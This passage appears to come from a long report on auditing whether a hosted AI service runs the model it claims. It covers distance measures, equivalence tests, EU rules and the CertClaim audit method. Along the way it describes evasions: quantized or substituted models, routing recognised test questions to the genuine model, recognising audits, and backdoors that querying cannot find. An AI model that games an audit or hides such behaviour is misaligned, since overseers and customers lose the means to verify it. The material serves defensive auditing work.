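The record also fits Anthropic's use of the name. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports the same of their successors. "Fable 5" has therefore always meant a set of weights plus its safeguards, including the invisible ones, which Anthropic had disclosed in the system card. On this view, an unpatched answer to the chip designer would have come from Mythos 5. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also says that every AI company suppresses some outputs in ways users can't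 see.

The last argument leaves out a difference between training and patching. Training changes the model that everyone then tests, whereas this patch applied only to flagged requests and was meant to make those answers worse than a customer would expect from the published tests. Anthropic ran its main alignment tests on the bare Mythos 5 model, and the additional tests with safeguards focused on misuse. Run-time changes can also have side effects. According to the system card, early prototypes of the safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. Anthropic found no increase in apparent distress with the version it launched, but that is little evidence of how reliable the weakened answers were.

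"This was Fable 5" was therefore true of the checkpoint and of the product Anthropic had described, but it did not identify the policy that produced the answer. Identifying that policy would have required the patch and the rule for applying it, and Anthropic had published neither in enough detail for an auditor to reproduce them. The configuration should include the patch and the rule, and the log should mark every step a patch affected. A company that rents its model can promise this only if the operator reports its patches.

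With visible fallback, the label shows that Opus 4.8 gave the answer, but after a silent patch the label still has the right name even though a different policy produced the answer. An auditor who noticed the difference could wrongly accuse an honest customer of swapping the model.

### The EU's rule for modified models

European law already has a rule for when a modified model counts as someone else's. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. ("Provider" here means the company responsible for the model, not the one that runs an agent and makes claims about it.) Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) cover who has these duties, including when they pass to a company that modifies another company's model.

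According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a modifier becomes a provider only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original. If X took 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations to train, the limit is 10<sup>24</sup>. The rule is meant to prevent companies that adapt a model from automatically taking on all of a provider's obligations. The law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models* that the test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that the compute figure is only a rule of thumb.

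According to another law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), later training by the original provider, or on its behalf, never creates a new model, however much compute it uses. The same training can therefore create a new model if the furniture maker does it, but not if X's developer does. This makes sense for assigning responsibility, because the original developer already has the duties, while a modifier that crosses the threshold takes on duties only for its modification.

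The compute threshold would fail as a test of whether two models behave alike. Fraser and colleagues used fewer than 15,000 questions and answers, far less than a third of the original training, and still got models that complied with harmful requests more often. If the furniture maker fine-tuned X on its old orders, the fine-tuning would almost certainly stay far below the threshold. The supplier would still want to know, because an agent trained on orders that the company often canceled may have learned to cancel.

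## Behavioral distance: sameness by what the model does

A model's ancestry is only indirect evidence of whether an agent that runs it will keep an agreement. The supplier could instead ask for a direct comparison of behavior, in which a modified model counts as X if its behavioral distance from X, on a stated set of inputs, is smaller than an equivalence margin declared in advance. This rule would accept a good distilled copy with none of X's weights and exclude a direct descendant that had learned to cancel agreements. Whether it works depends on the choice of distance measure, margin and inputs.

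### Total variation and KL divergence

The total variation between two distributions *P* and *Q* is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

Total variation equals the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any event. In the earlier example, X accepts, haggles or cancels with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and Y with 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Their total variation is 0.21, which is the difference between their probabilities of cancelling. A margin of 0.01 in total variation at a given decision means that the two models' probabilities for any action can differ by at most one percentage point.

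Reports on compressed models more often give the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is measured in nats and depends on the order of the two models. It is 0.131 nats from X to Y and 0.178 from Y to X. It is infinite if *Q* gives zero probability to something that *P* sometimes does. For example, setting top-k to 2 in X removes the cancelling token, so the divergence from plain X to this version is infinite, although the total variation is only 0.090. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) prefers total variation for this reason.

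Very small KL values also depend on the arithmetic used to calculate them. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that rounding a small Qwen model's scores to a coarser 16-bit format before the calculation changed the KL values for 8-bit copies by 31 to 124 percent. The arithmetic therefore has to be specified for any claim with a margin of 0.001 nats.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared KL divergence and total variation on 802 altered copies of 19 open models, most of them compressed and some with random noise added to their weights. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text and checked whether they ranked the same token first at each position. The share of positions where the top token changed was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. KL was less reliable,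 because the same value could mean up to four times as many changed tokens for one model and text as for another. Felicio also compared pairs of copies from different models and texts whose shares of changed tokens differed by at least 10 percent. KL ranked the two copies in the wrong order in 10.8 percent of these pairs, and total variation did so in 1.3 percent.

Copies with the same average KL from X can differ in average total variation, because total variation is roughly half the square root of KL for small differences. If a copy differs from X by 0.01 nats at each of 100 tokens, the average total variation is about 0.05. If it differs by 1 nat at a single token and matches X at the other 99, the average KL is still 0.01, but the average total variation can't exceed 0.01. Solutions to math problems resemble the second case, since most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account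 for most of the divergence.

### How small differences add up

The KL divergence between two models' complete texts is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the texts that the first model writes. A difference of 0.001 nats per token therefore becomes 1 nat over 1,000 tokens. Pinsker's inequality shows what this allows:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

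The bound on total variation is about 0.02 for one token and 0.71 for 1,000 tokens. The true value may be lower, but it can come fairly close to the bound. Suppose every token is an independent choice between two options. X picks each option half the time, while the copy picks one 52.2 percent of the time and the other 47.8 percent. The divergence is then 0.001 nats per token, and the total variation over 1,000 tokens is about 0.52. Someone who read one 1,000-token text from either model, chosen by a coin toss, could identify the model correctly 76 percent of the time.

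Much of this difference may be in wording that doesn't affect the deal. Grouping the texts that the harness parses into the same action can only reduce the total variation. A claim about conduct should therefore be based on the distance between actions rather than between texts.

Small differences at each step also add up over a run. If X never cancels and the copy has a 1 percent chance of cancelling at each of 50 steps, the total variation is 0.01 at every step, but the copy cancels in 39.5 percent of runs. Measurements like Felicio's can't show this effect, because both models read the same prepared text instead of continuing from their own earlier choices.

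### Benchmark scores and churn

Distance measures only how different a model is, so two models at the same distance can have very different benchmark scores. In one of Felicio's comparisons, two methods of removing weights from a Gemma model produced the same KL of 0.10 nats and nearly the same share of changed tokens on a set of school mathematics problems. One method lowered the model's accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, and the other raised it by 4.8.

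Equal scores can also hide a large difference, because a copy may lose some questions and gain others. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) therefore proposed reporting churn, the share of items on which two models differ in being right or wrong, which it calls "flips". Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, connect churn to the score. If the models differ on *V* of *N* items, and the copy is the one that gets a share *f* of those *V* items right, then

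$$\text{score}_{\text{copy}} = \text{score}_X + \frac{V(2f-1)}{N}$$

The score stays the same whenever *f* is one half, however large *V* is.

Nikolić and colleagues tested 28 compressed copies of one model and 41 of another. Over all the copies, a higher KL went with a lower benchmark score (correlations of −0.72 and −0.86). Among the copies closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically significant. KL still tracked how many answers changed, but not whether the changes were improvements. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) found that six models kept their accuracy as long as the KL from the original stayed below 0.01. The two results are compatible, since a small KL may rule out a serious loss without showing which of two good copies is better.

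The largest collection of churn figures is in Singh (2026), *Certifying Compressed Language Models*. Singh took published results for individual test questions and compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 pairings of a model with a task. The models had between 1.3 and 405 billion parameters. The median churn was 12.0 percent and the median change in score 2.2 percentage points, so churn was about five times as large. (The ratio within a typical pairing was lower, at 3.85.)

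In 145 of the pairings, the copy and the original had identical scores, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. The most extreme case was a set of 198 general-knowledge questions, where the copy lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others. A report of "no change in accuracy" would have been true, even though the outcome changed on a third of the questions.

Newer compression methods do less damage. Median churn was 13.7 percent for volunteer-made compressed copies of models from 2023, and 4.8 percent for more recent releases from one company. The change in score shrank by almost the same factor, so churn was about 5.2 times the change in score in both groups. Singh's data cover only the compressed models people chose to publish, so they are not a random sample.

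### Equivalence tests and declared margins

Singh also examined 17 published claims that a compressed model was as good, or nearly as good, as its original. The claims came from research papers, official model descriptions and vendors' documentation, and 16 met the criteria for inclusion. None of the 16 stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a test result, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model retained. None of the sources released the models' answers to individual test questions, which an outsider would need to repeat the comparison.

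This doesn't make the statements false, and Singh doesn't say that any of them are. Five sources reported too little for a numerical check. Singh estimates that 10 of the other 11 tested on enough questions to support a margin of 2 points, and that the last was borderline. The sources mostly lacked a stated margin against which readers could judge their claims.

An ordinary significance test can't supply the missing proof, because it looks for evidence of a difference. A provider could "pass" by testing on so few questions that no difference would show. Two one-sided tests, usually called TOST, put the burden of proof on the provider:

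1. The provider declares a margin *m* before it runs the evaluation.
2. It tests the hypothesis that the copy is worse than X by *m* or more, and separately the hypothesis that the copy is better by *m* or more.
3. The models count as equivalent only if the data reject both hypotheses. With each test at the 5 percent level, this means that the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely between −*m* and +*m*.

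The number of questions this takes depends on churn. Each question contributes −1, 0 or 1 to the difference in score, and if the true difference is zero, the variance of these contributions equals the churn *c*. Singh's formula for the number of questions is

$$n = \frac{(z_1+z_2)^2\,c}{m^2}$$

where $z_1 = 1.645$ corresponds to the 5 percent level and $z_2 = 0.842$ to an 80 percent chance of passing.

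Singh works this out for two 4-bit versions of the model Qwen2.5-7B, made by different methods and tested on 1,000 school mathematics problems. Their scores differed by only 0.58 points. But 9.12 percent of the problems went from right to wrong between one version and the other, and 8.54 percent went from wrong to right, for a churn of 17.66 percent. With a margin of 2 points, the formula gives

$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2 \times 0.1766}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}730$$

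With 1,000 problems, the confidence interval would extend about 2.2 points on either side of the measured difference, so no result could have passed, not even two identical scores.

The figure of 2,730 problems is too low for the stated purpose. It gives each of the two tests an 80 percent chance of rejecting its hypothesis, but both must reject, which happens only about 60 percent of the time if the true difference is zero. An 80 percent chance that both reject requires $z_2 = 1.282$, or about 3,780 problems. Singh's other requirements come from the same formula and are too low by the same factor.

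The comparison between benchmarks isn't affected. At a margin of 2 points, Singh's formula requires 749 questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, and 2,164 from MMLU, an easier test of general knowledge. MMLU needs more questions because its typical churn is 14.0 percent, against 4.8 percent for GPQA. The formula doesn't include difficulty. A margin of 1 point would require four times as many questions on either benchmark.

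For the bolt deal, the margin should be measured in the chance of a broken agreement, because that is what the supplier cares about. Suppose X cancels 9 percent of agreed orders in test negotiations, and the furniture maker wants to show that its modified model is within 2 percentage points of that. If the two models cancel at the same rate, the furniture maker needs about 3,500 test negotiations with each to have an 80 percent chance of passing. That is a lot, but software can run them without placing real orders.

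A supplier who wants to prove a violation must instead show that the difference is larger than the margin. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole and colleagues, 2025) studies such "tolerant" tests, which check whether the data fit any distribution within a given distance of the reference. A test that allows more distance is less able to detect a real departure. Often neither side will be able to prove its point. In 69 percent of Singh's older pairings and 78 percent of the newer ones, the data could neither establish equivalence within 2 points nor show any difference. The claim should therefore specify who has to provide the proof.

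### Comparing a hosted service with a reference

An auditor who can only send requests to a service doesn't see its probabilities and has to compare samples of its answers with samples from a trusted copy of X. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}\,k(y,y') + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}\,k(y,y')$$

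The function *k* measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both have the same character or token. The MMD is above zero if two answers from the same source are more alike than two from different sources.

Two models can differ even when the MMD between them is zero. Suppose one model writes "ship today" and "cancel tomorrow" equally often, while another writes "ship tomorrow" and "cancel today" equally often. Each word is equally common in its position under both models, so a word-by-word comparison gives an MMD of zero, even though the models never write the same message. Other choices of the kernel *k* would detect this difference but usually need far more samples.

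In simulations with an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration, such as quantization or watermarking, 77.4 percent of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services for four Llama models and found that 11 of them differed from the weights that Meta had released. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

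*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The auditor generates 100 answers to the same prompt with the trusted copy, scores all 101 by how highly the trusted copy ranks their tokens, and notes where the service's answer falls among the others. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land at any position, so over 100 prompts the positions should be spread evenly. A cluster at one end shows that the model is different.

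Zhu and colleagues tried this test and the MMD test on services that sent anywhere from none to all of their requests to a compressed copy. The table shows each test's average chance of detecting the substitution across these proportions. A test that flagged services at random, at the permitted false-alarm rate, would score 0.05.

| Compressed copy | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
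| Mistral, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Llama, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Gemma, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mistral, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Llama, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |

Neither test could reliably detect the 8-bit copies, and a third test in the study did no better. This could mean that the tests failed, or that the 8-bit copies are the same model for practical purposes. We can't tell which from these results, because none of the tests sets a margin for how much two copies can differ and still count as the same model. With a larger sample, the tests might well have detected the same copies.

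Benchmark scores are even less likely to expose quantization. For the newer releases in Singh's collection, the typical change in score was 0.9 points. On a test of 1,000 questions with typical churn, chance alone produces differences of about 0.7 points. If the auditor has only X's published score and not its individual answers, that figure rises to about 2.2 points for a model that gets half the questions right. Cai and colleagues (2025), cited by Zhu and colleagues, show that dishonest operators can avoid detection by quantizing the model, substituting another model at random, or evading benchmarks. An operator that recognizes test questions can send them to the real X.

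At the other extreme, a sensitive test may find a difference in nearly every comparison. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang and colleagues identify models by patterns in the numbers they produce when asked for random ones. When they compared services that offered the same model, the test found a difference in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to quantization and different low-level routines. If "the same model" required identical output distributions, hardly any two companies could truthfully say they offer the same model.

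Some measures can also count a model as different because of a formatting detail. The MMD test flagged Hugging Face's service for a Mistral model in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the detection rate fell to 21 percent. The missing space wouldn't matter to the supplier unless the harness couldn't read the message without it.

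### Drift through a series of small patches

Unlike exact equality, closeness within a margin doesn't carry over from one comparison to the next, so small changes add up, as with the repeated rounds of fine-tuning in the earlier example. If an operator patches X five times and each new version scores within 2 points of the one before, the score could fall from 80 to 70 even though every comparison was made correctly. A margin also can't sort models into families, which Zhang and Goldstein's test of shared ancestry could do, because each version matches its neighbors but the first and last don't match each other.

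Drift measured by KL can grow faster than the number of patches. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so five equal steps of 0.001 nats in the same direction add up to about 0.025 nats, not 0.005. MMD, as defined above, is also a squared distance and behaves the same way. The triangle inequality, which would limit the total to the sum of the steps, holds only for the square root of MMD, although Gao and colleagues state that it holds for MMD itself.

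The remedy is to compare every version with X itself. Each permitted version is then within 2 points of X, and any two are within 4 points of each other, no matter how many patches the operator makes. If the operator plans to retire X, someone has to keep its weights or a large set of its answers to the test inputs so that later versions can still be compared with it. The claim should also limit repeated attempts, since a version that differs from X by exactly the margin has up to a 5 percent chance of passing each time.

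### Rare inputs that an average conceals

All the measures so far average over inputs, and an average can be tiny even when the behavior on a few inputs is completely different. Suppose the furniture maker's model matches X except in one negotiation out of 10,000, where a certain phrase in the supplier's message makes it cancel. The average total variation is then at most 0.0001, and an auditor who runs 1,000 random negotiations has a 90 percent chance of never seeing the phrase.

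More testing helps find accidental faults but may not find deliberate ones. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of querying will reveal. In one construction, only an input with a valid digital signature triggers the backdoor, and nobody can produce that signature without the secret key. The largest distance over all possible inputs would expose such a model, but nobody can measure it by trying inputs.

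A behavioral claim can still put an upper limit on how often exceptions occur. If 3,000 randomly drawn negotiations include no improper cancellations, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 negotiations would include one. The auditor can also concentrate the tests on situations where a failure would be expensive, such as when the price of steel falls just after an agreement.

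Evidence of descent works better for rarer behaviors. If the hash of the deployed file matches X's, nobody has added a backdoor to the weights since X's release, however rarely it would trigger. If the backdoor was already in X, the statement "I run model X" is still true, and the supplier's complaint is against X's developer. A modified copy offers no such assurance unless someone checks each step of the modification.

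### Naming the inputs in the claim

Two models can behave similarly on one set of inputs and differently on another. In Gao and colleagues' audit, Groq's service for Llama 3.1 8B failed only on programming tasks, and Amazon's service for Llama 3 8B failed only on general instructions. Both passed when asked to continue a Wikipedia paragraph. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the same test to unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that a pass doesn't guarantee the service is faithful, because the test covers only the samples it used.

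A provider can always find inputs on which its model looks like X, so behavioral distance is arbitrary if the provider claims only that its model is "equivalent to X". Naming the inputs mostly solves this problem, because the other party can then judge whether they resemble its own business. For example, a match on encyclopedia articles is of little use to the supplier of bolts.

The claim also has to include the method for grading answers. Singh describes a model whose score on school mathematics problems rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent when the grading program used a different method to extract the final answer from the same outputs. The sampling settings, system prompt and harness have to match too, since a permitted change in any of them can change behavior more than a change of weights.

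For an agent, the inputs are complete histories rather than single questions. The auditor can compare how likely each model is to cancel at every step of logged negotiations. But logs from X contain only situations that X got into. If the modified model tends to annoy suppliers with its opening message, replaying X's logs will never show how it handles an annoyed supplier. The tests should include full negotiations that each model conducts from the start.

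Publishing the exact test cases would let the provider train its model on them. A safer claim gives a rule for drawing the cases, and the auditor draws them after the provider has fixed its configuration. The furniture maker's claim might then read: "In negotiations drawn at random from last year's types of steel order, with the same prompt, settings and harness, our model cancels after an agreement at a rate within 2 percentage points of X's."

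## Claiming a set of permitted configurations instead of one

A promise about cancellation rates holds only for the prompt, settings and harness specified in it, and the furniture maker will want to change some of these over time. If its claim fixes every detail, adding the company's holiday dates to the system prompt makes the claim false. But if the claim fixes only the name X, it stays true even when the company adds an instruction to cancel whenever steel gets cheaper. The furniture maker needs a claim that allows the first change but not the second.

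### Why a tolerance around one reference fails

Fixing a single reference configuration and accepting any service that behaves almost like it could reject honest configurations while accepting altered models. Lu and colleagues tested this idea on their honest coding service, which ran Qwen3.5-27B in nine configurations. They measured how far the agent's behavior in each configuration was from its behavior in the default one, on a scale where ordinary variation between audits is about 1. The median distance was between 4.6 and 13.5 for three honest configurations, but only 1.7 to 3.1 for three altered models: the developer's own 4-bit release, a copy with its refusals removed, and a copy with an edit meant to preserve its behavior.

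These honest services are farther from the default than the altered models are, so no single tolerance can accept the services and exclude the models. The smallest tolerance that accepted the honest services also accepted all three altered models, and it detected the substitution in only 26.3 percent of audits across all substitutes. Lu and colleagues suggest that the honest services are farther away because sampling settings and prompts shape a whole run, while a light alteration changes the weights only slightly.

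Larger samples make false accusations more likely when the evidence is compared with a single default configuration. Lu and colleagues found that quadrupling the number of tasks raised the average false accusation rate from 23.7 to 37.0 percent. The rate never exceeded 3.9 percent when they compared the same evidence with every permitted configuration.

### A contract made of cells

In CertClaim, the method that Lu and colleagues propose, the permitted configurations are part of the claim. They define a claim, which they also call a contract, as a pair

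$$(M, \mathcal{G}), \qquad \mathcal{G} = \{g_1, \dots, g_m\}$$

where *M* is the model and $\mathcal{G}$ is a finite set of configurations, or cells. Each cell fixes the sampling settings, the reasoning mode or effort, any system prompt and context that the provider adds, and the number format of the weights. For Qwen3.5-27B, the nine cells are:

- the default;
- the developer's recommended settings for reasoning (temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, top-k 20 and a penalty on tokens that have already appeared);
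- two sets of recommended settings with reasoning switched off;
- two system prompts, one generic and one that assigns the model a role;
- project notes that the provider inserts into the context;
- two 8-bit versions, one released by the developer and one that the serving software makes as it loads the model.

A service is honest if it runs *M* in one of these cells throughout an audit. The auditor doesn't need to know which one.

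The cells leave out the harness and the tools because the auditor here connects its own harness to the provider's service. With the purchasing agent, the furniture maker runs the harness, so the cells would have to include the harness's rules and the tool list. The auditor would also need a copy of the harness to find out how X behaves in each cell.

### How the auditor reaches a decision

1. The auditor runs the claimed model in every cell on newly generated coding tasks. For an open model, it uses the public weights, and for a closed one the developer's own service. Each cell gets between 4 and 16 batches of tasks.
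2. The auditor sends tasks of the same kind to the service under test. A batch contains three tasks, and the agent does each of them twice with one difference. For one task, the difference is an instruction to check the work. For another, it is a temporary failure of the first test run, and for the third, a visible test that contradicts the specification.
3. The auditor scores how the agent worked, for example in what order it inspected, edited and tested files, how many calls it made and how much it wrote. It also sends separate probes that examine the model's choice of tokens more directly. For open models, one of these is a version of Zhu and colleagues' rank-based test with a reference for each cell.
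4. For each cell, the auditor mixes the service's scores with the scores from step 1 and redivides them at random 1,999 times. The p-value is the share of divisions, counting the real one, in which the two groups differ at least as much as they really did. If 19 of the random divisions do, it is 20/2,000, or 0.01.
5. The auditor combines all the evidence about a cell *g* into one number. With $p_g^{\mathrm{in}}$ for the agent's work and $p_g^{(1)}, \dots, p_g^{(E)}$ for the *E* probes, this is

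$$p_g = \min\{1,\ (1+E)\,\min(p_g^{\mathrm{in}}, p_g^{(1)}, \dots, p_g^{(E)})\}$$

6. The auditor rejects the claim only if $p_g$ is at most 0.05 in every cell.

The factor 1 + *E* in step 5 corrects for the extra chances of a false alarm that several kinds of evidence create. The number of cells needs no correction, because the auditor must refute every cell before accusing a service. An honest service runs in one of the cells, and its $p_g$ for that cell is 0.05 or below in at most 5 percent of audits. The auditor therefore accuses an honest service in at most 5 percent of audits, however long the list is and however many tasks the audit includes.

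### Why all the evidence has to fit one cell

Suppose the furniture maker's contract has two cells, X with reasoning and X without it. With reasoning, X checks the budget before almost every offer and cancels 9 percent of agreed orders. Without reasoning, it seldom checks the budget and cancels 30 percent. The furniture maker secretly runs another model, which seldom checks the budget and cancels 9 percent. An audit might give these p-values:

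| Cell | Budget checks | Cancellations | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| X with reasoning | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| X without reasoning | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The auditor can reject the claim only by combining both kinds of evidence within each configuration. The budget checks fit X without reasoning and the cancellations fit X with reasoning, but neither configuration fits both. For each configuration, the auditor doubles the smaller p-value to account for the two kinds of evidence. The results rule out both configurations, so the auditor rejects the claim.

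Lu and colleagues found a similar case when they compared the 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B with the original in a cell without reasoning, using the rank-based probe at two temperatures. If the models were the same, about 10 percent of the ranks should be above 0.9. At a temperature of 0.5, 13.3 percent were, so the copy was nearly indistinguishable from the original. At 1.0, 58.9 percent were. A cell can therefore explain a service only if it matches it at both temperatures.

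Combining evidence within cells matters mainly when a provider serves its substitute in a permitted configuration. The combined rule then detected the 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B in every audit, while a rule that allowed a different cell for each kind of evidence detected it in 66.7 percent. For a 6-bit copy of the coding model Devstral, the rates were 100 and 33.3 percent. The two rules performed about equally well on substitutes in their default configuration.

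### Results for eight claims

The full study covers eight claims, three about open-weight models and five about closed ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5.5. Lu and colleagues tested the claims in 18 settings, each combining one claim with one of two harnesses and one of three task collections. The experiments involved 44 models and about 37,000 runs.

The AUC summarizes accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen audit of a substitute looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. CertClaim averaged 0.992, and none of six published methods averaged above 0.77. The table shows the results by type of substitute.

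| Substitute | CertClaim | Best of the six published methods |
|---|---|---|
| Model from another family | 1.000 | 0.877 |
| Another model from the same developer | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| Copy with further training or editing | 1.000 | 0.833 |
| Quantized copy | 0.998 | 0.889 |
| Merged copy | 0.877 | 0.728 |

The rate of false accusations ranged from 0 to 7.1 percent across the settings. The highest rate reflects 6 false accusations in 84 audits, which could easily happen by chance if the true rate were 5 percent.

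Most of the missed substitutes were versions of Devstral that Lu and colleagues had merged with the preceding release. The method usually missed merges in which the older release contributed only 10 or 25 percent of the mixture. Raising the number of probe prompts from 400 to 1,600 did not help detect these merges, although it raised the detection rate for the 6-bit copy from 8.3 to 91.7 percent. The method did detect equally light merges of another coding model with a sibling. Devstral and the merged copy behaved almost identically on this kind of task, so a missed merge would matter little to a supplier who cares only about conduct there, but it would matter to someone who paid for one exact checkpoint.

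Partial substitution was also harder to detect. In the hardest case, where 30 percent of the calls to GPT-5.6 Sol went to the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, the method detected the substitution in half of the audits, and using four times as many tasks didn't improve detection.

A dishonest provider could also try to recognize an audit and behave well during it. After training on ten leaked audits, a simple program recognized at least 99.6 percent of the invented coding tasks. When the tasks came from real software issues and the program had to tell them from other issues in the same projects, it recognized at most 1.1 percent. An auditor of the purchasing agent should therefore use negotiations that look like the furniture maker's ordinary orders.

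The results for the five closed models depend on an outside company's labels. Lu and colleagues reached these models through a commercial gateway, and they acknowledge that its labels don't prove which checkpoint was running. If the gateway had consistently served the wrong model under a given name, the method would have learned to recognize the wrong model.

### Who writes the list

Lu and colleagues wrote the contracts themselves from public documentation and common practice, with six to nine cells in each. Their guarantee protects only providers that stay within the contract's list of cells. They also tested a few harmless changes that were not on the list, such as a temperature of 1.3, but left them out of all their figures. It is therefore unclear how often the method would flag an honest provider whose settings are not listed.

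System prompts make this gap hard to close. The contract for Qwen3.5-27B has two system prompts, but a real provider may write its own and revise it every week, and a list of cells can't cover every harmless wording. The furniture maker could list its exact prompt and mark where dates and prices may change, but the auditor would then have to assume, or check with samples, that the model treats the permitted dates and prices alike.

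The provider is best placed to write the first draft of the list because it knows which changes it will need, but it also has a reason to make the list too long. The supplier can refuse a list that is too permissive, and a marketplace could publish standard lists so that small firms don't have to negotiate their own. Whoever writes the list has to finish it before the deal. Otherwise, the furniture maker could add a cell after the cancellation to explain it.

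### What a wide set still promises

A longer list can only make substitutes harder to catch. Lu and colleagues prove that the chance of catching a substitute is at most the permitted rate of false accusations plus the total variation distance between its audit results and those of the closest listed cell. Suppose the furniture maker lists a cell in which the system prompt makes X imitate model Y perfectly. The distance is then zero, and no audit that limits false accusations to 5 percent can catch Y more than 5 percent of the time.

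Ordinary cells seem to do less harm. The contract for Qwen3.5-27B permits reasoning to be on or off, which changes behavior a great deal, yet CertClaim still separated substitutes from honest services almost perfectly. Its probes can detect different weights even when the permitted behavior varies widely.

The supplier loses more from a set of permitted configurations than an auditor who only wants to identify the model does, because the supplier can only count on the conduct of the worst one. If the contract permits X with reasoning, which cancels 9 percent of orders, and X without it, which cancels 30 percent, the supplier can only count on a rate no worse than 30 percent. The furniture maker could also switch reasoning off just when a cancellation would be profitable, as in the earlier example with a range of temperatures. The contract should therefore state a limit on cancellations that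 holds in every permitted configuration, and the rule for choosing between them.

Continuous settings raise a practical problem, because a range of temperatures contains infinitely many configurations. Lu and colleagues cover the range with a grid of cells and show that this adds at most

$$\sqrt{n}\,L\,h, \qquad L = \frac{\sqrt{Nv}}{2\,\tau_{\min}^2}$$

to the probability of a false accusation. Here *n* is the number of tasks in the audit, *h* the largest distance between a permitted temperature and the nearest cell, *N* the number of tokens per task, *v* a limit on the variance of the model's token scores, and $\tau_{\min}$ the lowest permitted temperature. For three tasks of 1,000 tokens, a variance of 1 and a range from 0.5 to 1, the grid needs about 2,700 cells to keep the added risk below one percentage point. The formula assumes the worst case, so far fewer might do. It is still easier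 to permit a few exact temperatures.

### When the settings change during an audit

Lu and colleagues' definition of an honest service requires it to stay in one cell for the whole audit, but real services don't always do so. Anthropic changed the default reasoning effort of Claude Code twice in five weeks, and an audit that spanned one of those changes would have mixed two configurations.

Suppose the furniture maker runs half of its test negotiations with reasoning and half without. Its agent then cancels 19.5 percent of orders, which matches neither the 9 percent cell nor the 30 percent cell. With enough negotiations, the auditor would refute both cells and accuse an honest company. A single fixed reference has the same fault. The study doesn't measure this risk, because every honest audit in it came from a single cell.

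The auditor can sort the evidence by mode if something visible shows which mode was active, such as a bill that shows whether the model wrote hidden reasoning. Lu and colleagues prove that the auditor can then ignore cells in the other mode without raising the rate of false accusations, if the mode stays the same throughout the audit. If the mode changes, the auditor could run a separate comparison for each part of the audit, with a stricter threshold to allow for the additional test.

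The provider could also label every run with its cell, but it would have to do so before the run starts. Otherwise it could wait and pick the cell that best explained the outcome. For a deal like the one over the bolts, the simplest rule is that the furniture maker may change cells between deals but not during one.

### Why an 8-bit release can be permitted and a 4-bit one excluded

The contract for Qwen3.5-27B permits the developer's official 8-bit release but counts the official 4-bit release as a substitute. Both are derived from the same weights, so neither their origin nor their official status explains the difference.

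Behavior on coding tasks hardly explains it either. The 8-bit versions overlapped with the default, but the 4-bit release was also closer to the default than the same model with reasoning switched off. Using only the agent's behavior on these tasks, CertClaim detected the 4-bit release in at most 17.5 percent of audits, even with four batches of tasks. With the token probes, it detected the release in every audit. A provider that recognized half of the probe requests and sent them to the real model would have reduced the detection rate to 15 percent.

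A better reason is that the customer paid for the original. A 4-bit copy takes less memory and is usually cheaper to run, so a provider that charges for the original and serves the copy keeps the savings. An 8-bit copy also saves money, but it typically stays closer to the original, so a customer may accept it. The parties could instead apply an equivalence margin and permit any number format whose cancellation rate is within 2 percentage points of X's. The 4-bit release might then qualify, and a provider that used it would be honest by definition. CertClaim can enforce the list of permitted formats, but the parties have to decide what goes on it.

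### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

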